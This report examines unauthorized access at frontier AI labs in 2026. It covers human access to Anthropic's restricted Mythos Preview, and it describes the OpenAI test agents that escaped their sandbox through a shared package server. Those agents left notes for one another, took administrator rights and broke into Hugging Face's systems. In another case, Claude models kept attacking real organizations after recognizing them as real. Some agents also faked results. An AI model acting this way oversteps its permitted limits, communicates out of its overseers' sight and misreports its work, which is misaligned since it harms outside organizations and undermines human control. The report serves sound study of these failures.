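# Unauthorized access at frontier AI laboratories: incidents, independent reviews and disclosure

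## Frontier laboratories, their models and their test environments

On 7 April 2026, the AI developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it would give only to selected companies. A handful of people in a private online forum began using it without permission the same day, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (Arab News, 2026). They apparently got in through a supplier's computer systems, and one of them was a contractor for Anthropic, according to Fortune's (2026) summary of the Bloomberg report.

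In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped the computers meant to contain them and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that the agents were looking for material that would help them pass a hacking test.

Both are cases of unauthorized access, which means entering or using a model, a computer system or data without permission from whoever has the right to give it. In April, people gained access to a model that its developer had withheld from them. In July, models got into computers that belonged to someone else, without any person directing them there. Both cases began at frontier developers, also called laboratories, which are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Much of what went wrong is hard to follow without knowing what these companies keep from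 outsiders, whom they let in, and how they test a model before anyone else may use it.

### What a laboratory protects, and who may use it

A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model on their own hardware. Theft of weights is worse than misuse of an account because a developer can close an account but cannot take back a copied file, and the thief can run the model without the filters that the developer puts around its own service. The Next Web reported that Anthropic had no evidence that the Mythos group had got beyond the supplier's environment, so the group appears to have used the model without copying its weights. After the July intrusion, OpenAI deactivated the research model that had carried out most of it, encrypted the model's weights and restricted its own researchers' access.

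A restricted model is one that its developer offers only to chosen users or keeps for internal use. According to Security Boulevard's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Restricted Mythos AI Cybersecurity Tool* (2026), Anthropic described Mythos Preview as too dangerous for public release and gave it to more than 40 technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft and the security firm CrowdStrike, so that they could find and repair weaknesses in important software. OpenAI's research model was a prototype that the company never intended to release. Such a prototype has no customers who might notice odd behaviour, so outsiders depend almost entirely on the developer for information about it.

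Laboratories also protect what they use to make models. OpenAI's list of its internal resources, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, includes checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and technical documentation. A rival could use the code and research to catch up. Evaluation data need protection because a test score means very little if the model has already seen the answers.

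Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that prove a right of access. A token is a string of characters that a program presents in place of a password, and a system will usually treat anyone who presents it as the rightful owner. Credentials are valuable mainly because they give access to other assets. Programs need them as much as people do, so a large company has a great many scattered across its systems. In July the agents used Hugging Face users' credentials that were already exposed on the public internet. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists several of the company's own service credentials among the things the intruder reached. The company revoked and replaced them, and advised its users to replace theirs.

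Legitimate access varies by role. A selected customer can typically send requests to a model and read its replies, while some members of staff can reach weights, code and the machines that run the training. Contractors, suppliers and evaluation firms fall between these levels. Contractors and suppliers do part of the laboratory's work, often on their own systems. Evaluation firms build or run tests and may need a version of a model that no customer has seen. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to host embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside a laboratory for a period. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work there for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a stay of six weeks. Each additional person or organization with access creates another possible route for unauthorized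 access, and the laboratory does not run all of the systems involved.

### Agents, evaluations and test environments

A language model on its own produces text. It becomes an agent when developers connect it to software that runs the commands it writes and returns the results. The model then uses each result to write the next command, for hundreds or thousands of steps if needed. OpenAI gave its agents tools that included a command line, the programming language Python, a browser and a package installer, according to its technical report on the incident (August 2026).

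A run is one attempt at a task, and a transcript is the record of a run. A transcript contains the commands and their results, and often the model's written-out reasoning (its "chain of thought"), so reviewers can sometimes tell how an agent understood its situation when it did something it should not have done. There are far too many transcripts for people to read. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company had 141,006 runs to go through when it searched its records in July. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), the three outside researchers who examined the Hugging Face intrusion, had only about 1,300 transcripts, but these were very long. They concede in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

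An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Tests of hacking skill are often "capture the flag" challenges, in which an agent proves that it has broken into a computer by retrieving a piece of arbitrary data, the flag, hidden there. Anthropic began such tests in February 2025 with a set of 40 challenges. ExploitGym, the set that OpenAI was using in July 2026, has 898 tasks and tests whether an agent can turn a software weakness into a working attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models before the intrusion. Wijk and colleagues add that some tasks were unintentionally impossible because the weakness could not be used for an attack.

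The test environment, or sandbox, is the set of computers on which a model is tested, and it should be separate from every other system. Models are also trained in such environments. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and the training process strengthens behaviour that led to high scores. An agent can therefore get out of its environment during training as well as during a test.

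A simple example shows why separation is difficult. Testers tell an agent to find a hidden string of characters on a practice machine. The agent works from a temporary virtual computer that is meant to reach only the practice machine. Soon the agent needs a program that its computer lacks. Programmers ordinarily download such software packages from public registries on the internet, but the testers do not want to give an agent with hacking skills unrestricted internet access. So they set up a server inside the laboratory that fetches packages from the public registries, keeps copies and hands them out on request. The agent is allowed to connect to this server, which is allowed to connect to the internet.

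OpenAI used roughly this arrangement, with Artifactory, a product of the software company JFrog that OpenAI ran on its own machines, as the go-between. The arrangement is sound as long as the go-between does nothing for an agent except deliver packages. If a flaw makes it pass on other traffic, the agent can reach the internet. OpenAI also meant its agents to work apart and started them on separate machines, but they all drew their packages from the same server, and Wijk and colleagues understood that Artifactory was never designed to hide one user's activity from another. The agents' isolation from the internet and from each other therefore both depended on a single third-party product.

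The strictness of the separation also varied. Some of OpenAI's tasks ran without internet access, while others needed a browser and were given limited, supervised use of one. A statement that a model "had no internet access" therefore describes how someone configured a particular environment, or believed they had. In the runs that Anthropic later singled out, the instructions stated that there was no internet access, but there was, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that supplied the environment.

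### Why testers switch safeguards off

Developers train publicly released models to refuse certain requests. They also run classifiers, separate programs that look for dangerous activity and block it. These protections can block legitimate work too. When Hugging Face tried to use commercial models to analyse the record of the attack on its own systems, the providers' filters blocked the material because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out.

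OpenAI and Anthropic run cyber evaluations with some safeguards off to find out what the underlying model can do at its most capable. They use the results to decide which protections the released version needs. If the classifiers stayed on, they would cause refusals, and the score would reflect the classifiers as much as the model. The number of safeguards turned off varies by case. The Claude models in Anthropic's incidents lacked the usual classifiers and monitoring but kept their safety training. OpenAI's models ran without the production classifiers and with a reduced tendency to refuse hacking tasks.

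Without those protections, safety depends almost entirely on the test environment's containment. Anthropic acknowledges that such tests are safe only if containment holds, and says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its models did. OpenAI makes a similar claim about its own production safeguards. Both claims are plausible, but each company is judging its own product. The argument for switching off a filter that blocks is good, but it does not obviously apply to a monitor that only alerts staff, since an alert need not interfere with the agent's work or change its score. Both companies have since promised to monitor their tests more closely.

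### The organizations involved

OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models, including GPT‑5.6 Sol, one of its models involved in the July intrusion. Anthropic makes the Claude models, including the Mythos line. Hugging Face runs a platform where developers publish and download AI models and datasets, many of them free to use, so agents looking for test answers had reason to search there.

Irregular, an Israeli company formerly called Pattern Labs, tests AI models for their usefulness to attackers and their resistance to attack. Its customers' models include Claude and ChatGPT, according to SecurityWeek's *Irregular Raises $80 Million for AI Security Testing Lab*. Irregular supplied the environments in Anthropic's three incidents. METR is a research organization that evaluates what AI agents can do. The Decoder reported that it had documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users'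 intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review the inquiries into the worst ones. Redwood Research studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they are not trustworthy, and one of its staff joined two from METR to examine the Hugging Face intrusion. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests frontier models, including their ability to carry out long attacks on computer networks.

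### Main events of 2026

- 7 April: Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview, and outsiders begin using it the same day.
- 21 April: Bloomberg reports the outsiders' access; Anthropic says that it is investigating.
- April: The earliest of the entries into outside companies' systems that Anthropic will discover in July takes place.
- 12 May: An OpenAI agent in a training run leaves a note for other agents on the shared package server.
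- 26 May: OpenAI agents reach the internet through that server.
- 26 June: OpenAI agents obtain administrator rights on the server.
- 4–5 July: The server fails under the agents' activity, and OpenAI takes it offline.
- 7 July: OpenAI resumes its cyber evaluations.
- 8 July: OpenAI agents regain access to the internet.
- 11–13 July: The agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems.
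- 16 July: Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose agents were behind it.
- 19 July: A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate.
- 20 July: OpenAI connects its agents with the intrusion and informs Hugging Face.
- 21 July: OpenAI discloses its part in public.
- 23–24 July: Anthropic stops its cyber evaluations, searches its transcripts and finds three incidents.
- 27 July: Anthropic sends notice to Irregular and the affected organizations.
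- 30 July: Anthropic publishes its account of the three incidents.
- July or August: An agent of Meta's also leaves a test environment and reaches an outside organization's systems, according to Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*.
- 5 August: CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) describes unauthorized actions by agents running on Mythos 5 and GPT‑5.6 Sol in security evaluations.
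- August: A coalition of 15 US states demands transparency from OpenAI, as the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General announced in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.
- 26 August: OpenAI publishes its technical report, and METR and Redwood Research publish their investigation.
- 10 September: Muncaster (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, reports a fourth case at Anthropic.
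- 20 September: An OpenAI agent leaves its test environment during a training run and reaches an outside chatbot, according to a later complaint by the state of California.
- 26 September: Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports for Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers are looking into tens of thousands of security incidents.
- 13–16 November: Transluce and Apollo Research announce their embedded assessments at OpenAI.
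- 16 November: California sues OpenAI, alleging more than 80 losses of control over its agents; no court has tested the allegations, IBTimes UK notes in *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

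## What counts as unauthorized access, and what counts as one incident

Anthropic reported three incidents in July 2026. In September, Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands, and in November, California alleged more than 80 at OpenAI. These figures may all be accurate, because each source counts something different, and some of what they count involves no unauthorized access. Comparing them requires defining both unauthorized access and what counts as one incident.

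### Actor, system, act and permission

Access is unauthorized when a person or an AI agent enters or uses a model, a computer or a store of data without permission from whoever has the right to give it. The definition covers use as well as entry because people can use a model without getting into the machines that run it, as the group that gained access to Mythos Preview seems to have done.

Most of the difficulty lies in permission, which has to come from the system's owner or someone acting for the owner. Whoever gives an agent its task is often neither. OpenAI could let its agents attack the practice machines in a hacking test because it controlled those machines, but it could not authorize them to enter Hugging Face's servers. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that California alleges OpenAI's models obtained non-public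 data from Australian government websites in June 2026. Only the Australian authorities could have authorized that access.

The definition does not depend on intent, knowledge or harm. During one of Anthropic's tests, a model published a malicious software package, and a security company's automatic scanner installed it. The model had not targeted that company and, according to Anthropic, did not know it existed. This still counts as unauthorized access because the model obtained the company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems. An intruder who looks around and leaves without causing damage has also had access, and the owner still has to replace passwords and check the data.

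Keeping the definition this narrow makes it easier to apply. Logs can often show whether someone entered a system, and the owner can confirm whether they had permission, but investigators have to infer an agent's intent from its commands and written reasoning.

One objection is that the definition puts an agent misled by its testers in the same category as one that knowingly breaks in. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* uses different criteria. It lists cases in which agents took steps "clearly against the user's intention" and grades each for overreach and deception. A METR progress report (2026) describes overreach as how far the agent *knowingly* went beyond its intended scope. That suits METR's purpose of judging whether agents would act against the people in charge of them, but a company whose database an agent has just read needs to know about the access whatever the agent's reasoning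 was. Knowledge and intent matter for judging how serious an incident was and how to prevent another one, but an investigator doesn't need to establish either to determine whether access occurred.

### Events that resemble unauthorized access

A customer who asks a model for help with a fraud is misusing it, but this is not unauthorized access because the developer gave that customer access. Developers can counter misuse with filters and account bans, but they need tighter control of logins and networks to address unauthorized access.

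Accidental publication involves no intruder, because people can read material on the open internet without getting past any barrier. In spring 2026, for example, Anthropic accidentally exposed internal files and the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. Such a mistake can harm a company as much as a break-in. Agents can also leak data. Mills reports that OpenAI's agents put 53 images from ChatGPT users online, which would be a leak even if the agents had permission to handle the images.

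An attempt that fails is at most a near miss, an event that could have led to unauthorized access or harm but did not. Near misses are worth recording because they indicate what might happen to a target with weaker defenses. But if investigators counted them together with successful intrusions, a single run could make up most of the total. In another of Anthropic's tests, for example, a model scanned roughly 9,000 targets on the internet and broke into one company's application.

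A software vulnerability is a weakness in a program that can exist for years before anyone uses it. OpenAI's agents gained access when they exploited a previously unknown vulnerability in the package server to reach the internet. Access does not require a sophisticated flaw. Anthropic's models got in with basic techniques, through openings that included weak passwords and services that required no login.

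Unauthorized access can lead to the theft of weights, but an employee whose job includes handling them could also steal them using a valid login.

### Hard cases

An agent that finds a password on a public web page is authorized to use it only if the owner published it as an invitation, and the fact that the password works is no evidence of that. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used credentials found on public web pages, and one of Anthropic's models read some from a debug page (a page that helps programmers trace faults) that a company had left exposed. A password published by mistake differs from a published file because it protects something else, which its owner still wants closed. The mistake makes entry easier but doesn't permit it. The exception is a demonstration account whose owner posts the password so that visitors can try a product.

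Anthropic's test instructions wrongly told the models that they had no internet access and were in a simulation, but the models reached the real systems of three organizations. This is still unauthorized access under the definition, because neither Anthropic nor its partner Irregular could give permission on those organizations' behalf. The false instructions do matter in judging who was at fault. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, since the models arguably had good reason to think that what they found was part of the exercise. That argument is stronger for some runs than for others. In four runs against one company, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually identified the target as real in its written reasoning, but it never stopped for that reason. An unreleased research model stopped once it reached the same conclusion about a different company.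 Both models had unauthorized access, but this difference is relevant to how they should be trained.

An actor can also have permission to use a system for one purpose and use it for another. OpenAI's agents had properly issued credentials for the shared package server, and they used it to build a message board that nobody had sanctioned. A workable rule is to count access as unauthorized when the actor reaches a system, or a part of one, that the owner had closed to it, whether by a technical barrier or by a clear rule about who may enter. Under this rule, the message board was misuse by permitted users, however serious its consequences. The agents' access became unauthorized when they went through the server to the internet, which OpenAI had closed to them, and again when they took administrator rights. A stricter rule, under which permission to download covers nothing else, would make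 every message unauthorized use, but it is less workable because it would also count an office worker who books a holiday on the company's computer as an intruder.

The rule also helps classify the case of DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts there from OpenAI's agents, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026); people had made about 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents' access was unauthorized if they had to get around a block, but if the wiki let any visitor write, they misused access that was open to everyone.

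Access through a valid login can also be unauthorized. Suppose a contractor, like the one in the Mythos group, has an account issued for other work that can open a restricted model. An account's configuration is usually good evidence of what the owner allows, but a clear rule outweighs a mistaken setting, and Anthropic had announced that only selected companies would get Mythos Preview. A supplier cannot grant access that the developer has reserved for others, either. A contractor who was never told about the restriction may be blameless, but the access is still unauthorized.

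### Why the incident counts differ

The Hugging Face intrusion is usually described as one incident. According to California's complaint, about 700 agents took part. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that they carried out roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days and also compromised credentials on four other platforms. These events count as one incident if the unit is the campaign, up to five if it is the affected organization, about 700 if it is the agent, and many thousands if it is the action. OpenAI likewise refers to the 17,000 posts on DSEwiki as a single "wiki incident". Any of these units is acceptable, but readers need to know which one a source uses to interpret its total.

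The published totals differ in this way. METR's list has 44 incidents, and the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges more than 80 losses of control, compared with Anthropic's three and the tens of thousands that Mills reported.

| Total | Source | What counts as one | Where the cases come from | Out of how many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
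| 3 | Anthropic | An outside organization whose systems a Claude model entered | Anthropic's own cyber evaluations, as of 30 July 2026 | 141,006 runs |
| More than 80 | California Attorney General | An occasion on which OpenAI "lost control" of its agents | Testing at OpenAI, by the company's own account to the state | No figure given with the total |
| Tens of thousands | Mills | A case in which a model took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic | Internal testing and real use, including failed attempts and some tests meant to provoke misbehaviour | Hundreds of thousands of runs or more |
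| 44 | METR | A case in which an agent acted clearly against its user's intention | METR's tests, public documents and two anonymous company reports | None; the list is a selection |

Anthropic's figures are the easiest to break down because the company published the most detail. It counts three incidents because its models entered the systems of three organizations. The incidents involved six runs, four of them against the same organization. Counting by cause gives one, since Anthropic traces the open connection in all three incidents to a single misunderstanding with Irregular. Counting by machine gives at least 15, the number of real systems that ran the booby-trapped package. The number of organizations is most useful for counting victims, the number of runs for studying how often the models behave this way, and the number of causes for preventing a repetition.

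Six runs out of 141,006 is one in 23,501. How reassuring that is depends on how many of those runs actually had an open internet connection, which Anthropic does not state. It describes them as runs in which Claude "could have obtained internet access." If the connection was open in 600 of them, for example, a model broke into a real organization's systems in one of every hundred runs in which it had the opportunity. The low overall rate would then reflect how rarely the environment was misconfigured, and would offer little reassurance about what the models do when it is.

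The tens of thousands in Mills's report must refer to something far more common than break-ins. At Anthropic's rate, about 21 of 500,000 runs would end in a break-in. Ten thousand incidents in the same number of runs would be 2 percent, some 470 times as frequent. The descriptions Mills obtained from unnamed sources explain the gap, because they include escapes from sandboxes and hijacked websites, but also message boards and "self-prompting", which need not involve entering any system. Some of the attempts failed, and most of the episodes so far are not known to have caused harm outside the companies. The headline's term for all of these is "security incidents", which suggests something narrower than the article describes.

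Even a precise rate can mislead when the test is unusual. Mills cites Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, according to which the model tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5 percent of certain test runs. In those runs, the testers had deliberately set tasks that no model could solve without escaping. The 1.5 percent is about 350 times the rate of break-ins in the July review, but because it measures attempts on such tasks, the comparison gives no reason to think that Opus 5.5 is more dangerous than the models in the July incidents.

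California's complaint attributes its total to OpenAI, which allegedly admitted to the state that it lost control of agents "over 80 times during testing", but the passage does not explain what losing control means. The complaint also describes agents compromising OpenAI's own infrastructure, so the 80 may include events with no outside victim. The wording became stronger as the number spread. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", and his office called it "one of at least 80 cyber incidents", a phrase quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). A "cyber incident" suggests an attack on somebody's computers, which is more than an unexplained loss of control. IBTimes UK rightly cautions that these are cases reported by the company, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks.

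The number is still informative. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that it is higher than what OpenAI had disclosed and what outside researchers had found. California accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about. OpenAI replies that it has engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and that every major laboratory faces the same problem. Without details, nobody outside the company can work out how many of the 80 were unauthorized access.

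OpenAI has published figures in other units. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, released on 16 September with six accompanying reports, covers instances of misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what a model's developers want. The company has also informed more than 100 organizations of incidents involving unauthorized activity by its agents, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity*. This is consistent with the figure of 80, because one escaped agent can reach several organizations, and OpenAI may be notifying some organizations about events it would not describe as a loss of control. The total may rise, since OpenAI is still searching roughly 50 petabytes of data.

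METR's 44 cases are the most carefully described of these, but they are the least suitable for estimating how common such behaviour is. METR had them by May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face intrusion. Eighteen come from its own evaluations, where it judged more than 100 solutions to be cheating and kept the most interesting after a quick review. It left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. Some of the 44 are not access incidents, because an agent that fabricated a result may have stayed within the systems it had permission to use.

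Of the 24 cases that METR took from public documents, 21 are from system cards, the reports Anthropic publishes with its models, and three are from an OpenAI blog post. This difference is probably due in large part to how much each company publishes, and it does not show that Anthropic's agents misbehave seven times as often. METR warns that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch.

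## People who reached restricted models and laboratory systems

These totals all count what AI agents did. People have also reached laboratories' models and internal systems without permission, mostly by routes that any large company must guard against: a supplier's access, a colleague's login, a job inside the company, or an account opened under a false name. Laboratories have published far less about these cases than about their agents, so more of the evidence comes from unnamed sources and court papers.

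### How outsiders came to use Mythos Preview

The people who started using Mythos Preview on 7 April belonged to a private channel on the chat service Discord, where members hunt for information about unreleased AI models. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* quotes Bloomberg's explanation of how they got in. One member did contract work for a company that evaluated Anthropic's models and already had permission to use some of those models and the software for testing them. The group correctly guessed where Anthropic was hosting Mythos Preview, based on the format Anthropic had used for earlier models.

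They reportedly knew the format from data stolen from Mercor, a startup that recruits people to help train AI models and works with several leading developers. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that the attackers got into Mercor through LiteLLM, an open-source tool that another hacking group had compromised, and allegedly took about four terabytes of data. Much of it was personal information about job candidates, but Mercor also handles data for AI developers, and Meta paused its contracts with the company.

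The stolen Mercor data only helped the group guess where the model was hosted, which should not be enough to use it. The group seems to have got in because the contractor's account had permission to use the model. If that account had been limited to the models the contractor was evaluating, a correct guess would not have given the group access. It is less clear how the other members got in. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* describes the group as using the contractor's credentials, which would mean they shared a login, while the longer extract refers only to the contractor's access.

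Nearly all of this depends on one person. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) cites documentation that its reporters viewed and a source who requested anonymity for fear of reprisal. The wording of the extract suggests this source was the contractor. If so, the source had first-hand knowledge but also a strong reason to make the group look harmless. The source said that the members wanted to play with new models, and that they never asked Mythos Preview for help with hacking but built simple websites instead, partly to avoid Anthropic's attention. The source also claimed that the group could use several other unreleased Anthropic models, which would make the breach considerably larger.

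Anthropic confirmed much less than Bloomberg reported. On 22 April, it told CBS News that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a supplier's environment and had detected no breach elsewhere (*Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*). This is compatible with Bloomberg's account, because a supplier that evaluates models needs access to them, and someone who misused that access could reach the model without breaking into Anthropic's own systems.

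The outcome of the investigation is not publicly known. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) says that the group still had access when Bloomberg published its report. VKTR later reported that Anthropic had not confirmed how the users got in, whether it had shut them out, or whether they had used the model's hacking abilities. Anthropic does not appear to have published any findings since. The company is unlikely to have left a known route open for months, but there is no public confirmation that it closed this one.

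David Lindner, chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such a leak was bound to happen and estimated that thousands of people at the selected companies could probably use the model. His point about numbers is sound but only partly applies here, because the reported route ran through a contractor who evaluated models, and a shorter list of partner companies would not have closed it. Lindner's further conclusion that China must already have got in doesn't follow. The group's success is evidence that a route existed, and a foreign intelligence service might have found the same one, but nothing made public indicates that any did.

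### Accounts opened under false pretences

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from nearly everyone. It sells its ordinary models widely, but does not offer them commercially in China. In February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic accused the Chinese AI developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to get around this restriction and hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

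The alleged purpose was distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A competitor can also use distillation to gain some of a model's abilities without paying for the research behind them.

Anthropic's figures are consistent with each other. It attributes more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 13 million to MiniMax, for a total of at least 16.55 million. MiniMax accounts for nearly four-fifths of the total and DeepSeek for less than 1 percent. The average is roughly 690 exchanges per account. A busy legitimate customer could easily produce that many, so a developer would have trouble spotting such a campaign by looking at accounts one at a time.

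It is harder to judge whether Anthropic named the right companies, because it relied on internet addresses, data about the requests and information from other firms, most of which outsiders cannot check. Anthropic also competes with all three companies and used the same post to argue for export controls on advanced chips. These are reasons to treat the accusation as one party's account, though they don't make it false.

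If the accusation is right, this was unauthorized access as well as a breach of contract, because Anthropic clearly restricted who could use its service and the account holders hid their identities.

### Insiders

Employees already have much of the access that outsiders must gain by deception, so a company has to distinguish theft from ordinary work. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, allegedly began copying information about the company's supercomputing data centers to his personal cloud account in 2022, according to SC Media's *Ex-Google employee indicted for AI trade secret theft*. Prosecutors alleged that he was secretly working for technology firms in China at the same time. Agents arrested him in March 2024. A federal jury convicted him in January 2026 of stealing thousands of pages of confidential material, according to a Reuters article carried by The Indian Express in November.

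The case at OpenAI is still an allegation that no court has ruled on. On 30 September 2026 the company found an audio recorder hidden behind a television in an executive conference room, according to the criminal complaint described in The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). Federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October, and prosecutors charged him with intercepting private conversations or trying to. He had joined the company in July 2025 and had no authorization to use the room, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices*. OpenAI believes the recorder had been there since about 28 September. Around 5 October, its security staff allegedly found a second one in a bag with the engineer's wallet and identification.

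The complaint alleges that he planned to place more devices and had asked about meeting rooms and calendars. According to a court filing described by Reuters, he used an AI tool meant for OpenAI's staff to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia, his home country. The filing also describes regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture. Prosecutors have not explained what he meant to do with any recordings. US Attorney General Todd Blanche called the case an alleged attempt to steal sensitive communications and spoke of a threat to national security, but the charge concerns eavesdropping.

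OpenAI fired the engineer and said it had no indications "at this time" that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. Recording a conversation falls outside this report's definition of unauthorized access, but it can expose the same secrets, as people in that room often discussed research and product plans. The alleged searches are harder to classify. The engineer was allowed to use the internal tool, so they would be misuse by a permitted user unless OpenAI had closed those documents to him. A tool that answers questions about a whole company's documents also lets an insider find information without knowing where it is kept.

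### Staff warnings at OpenAI

Reuters reported that several former employees were not surprised by the recorder. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told the agency that staff had been raising security concerns with senior leaders and the board since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

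Their main complaint was that ordinary employees could see too much. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access to the code could read the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. Much of the research documentation was on GitHub, a service for sharing code, and on the workplace chat service Slack. Three of the people added that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including its sandboxes. Researchers often modified these tools, and the changes were not always checked for new weaknesses. Reuters describes a concern about outsiders breaking in, but the same lack of review could also make it easier for an agent to escape a sandbox.

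OpenAI disputes part of this. It told Reuters that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository does not contain model weights. It also said that it now regularly reviews the security of its internal tools, which is consistent with the claim that it previously did not. A spokesperson, Elana Widmann, described OpenAI as one of the most targeted organizations in the world and said that its recent actions showed that its security program was working. One of Reuters' sources said that in August, after the Hugging Face intrusion, an executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work.

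DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a republished New York Times report, describes a second set of warnings, which two employees emailed to executives months before the Hugging Face intrusion. The employees worried that nobody was adequately monitoring the newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time, and the two employees said no new protections followed. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Times that the company takes security concerns seriously and recognizes "a need to move faster" in improving its practices.

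These emails are better evidence than the recollections that Reuters gathered, because the Times saw the messages and the employees wrote them before anything went wrong. People tend to remember warnings that came true, and large companies receive many that don't. The employees also identified a specific weakness that later mattered. Neither report can establish how many other warnings the executives had to consider, or what acting on this one would have required.

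Tighter security slows AI research by closing off code and discussions. The field grew out of universities, and laboratories have kept some of the openness of universities because it attracts researchers and helps them build on each other's work. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" in such a tense competition. He meant this as a description of their priorities, and it matches what the two employees say they heard.

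### From the 2023 intrusion to break-ins with AI

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about the design of the company's technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024), another republished New York Times article, reports that the intruder did not reach the systems where the company builds and keeps its models. Executives told the staff and the board that April, but the public learned of the intrusion only from the press more than a year later. The executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. OpenAI told Jackson that it had identified and fixed the underlying problem (*OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*, 2024).

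Reuters has since reported that the stolen details concerned GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, and that the company says the hacker saw only Slack channels open to all staff. An intruder with any one employee's access could read all of those channels. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, sent board members a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to keep its secrets from China. OpenAI rejects his description of its security, including his account of this incident.

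The following year the research organization RAND published a scale for judging how well a laboratory protects its most valuable files. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues listed 38 ways in which someone might steal weights and defined five security levels by the attackers that a laboratory could probably stop:

- Level 1: amateurs.
- Level 2: professional hackers who make a moderate effort or attack whatever target is easiest.
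- Level 3: criminal syndicates and insiders.
- Level 4: most routine operations by the world's leading hacking organizations, such as the intelligence services of major states.
- Level 5: most of the operations to which those organizations give top priority.

The recommendations included keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems and reducing the number of people who can reach them. The scale applies only to weights, so a laboratory could reach level 4 and still let a contractor's account open a restricted model, which doesn't require access to the weight files.

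Since 2024 attackers have gained help from AI. In July 2026 three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI used one of Anthropic's models to break into ChatGPT accounts that belonged to OpenAI employees. Reuters reports that they then reached some internal systems, including the shared code repository. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred intruders, but an AI agent can search that much material quickly. OpenAI thanked the researchers and said it had taken steps to reduce the risk of similar attacks.

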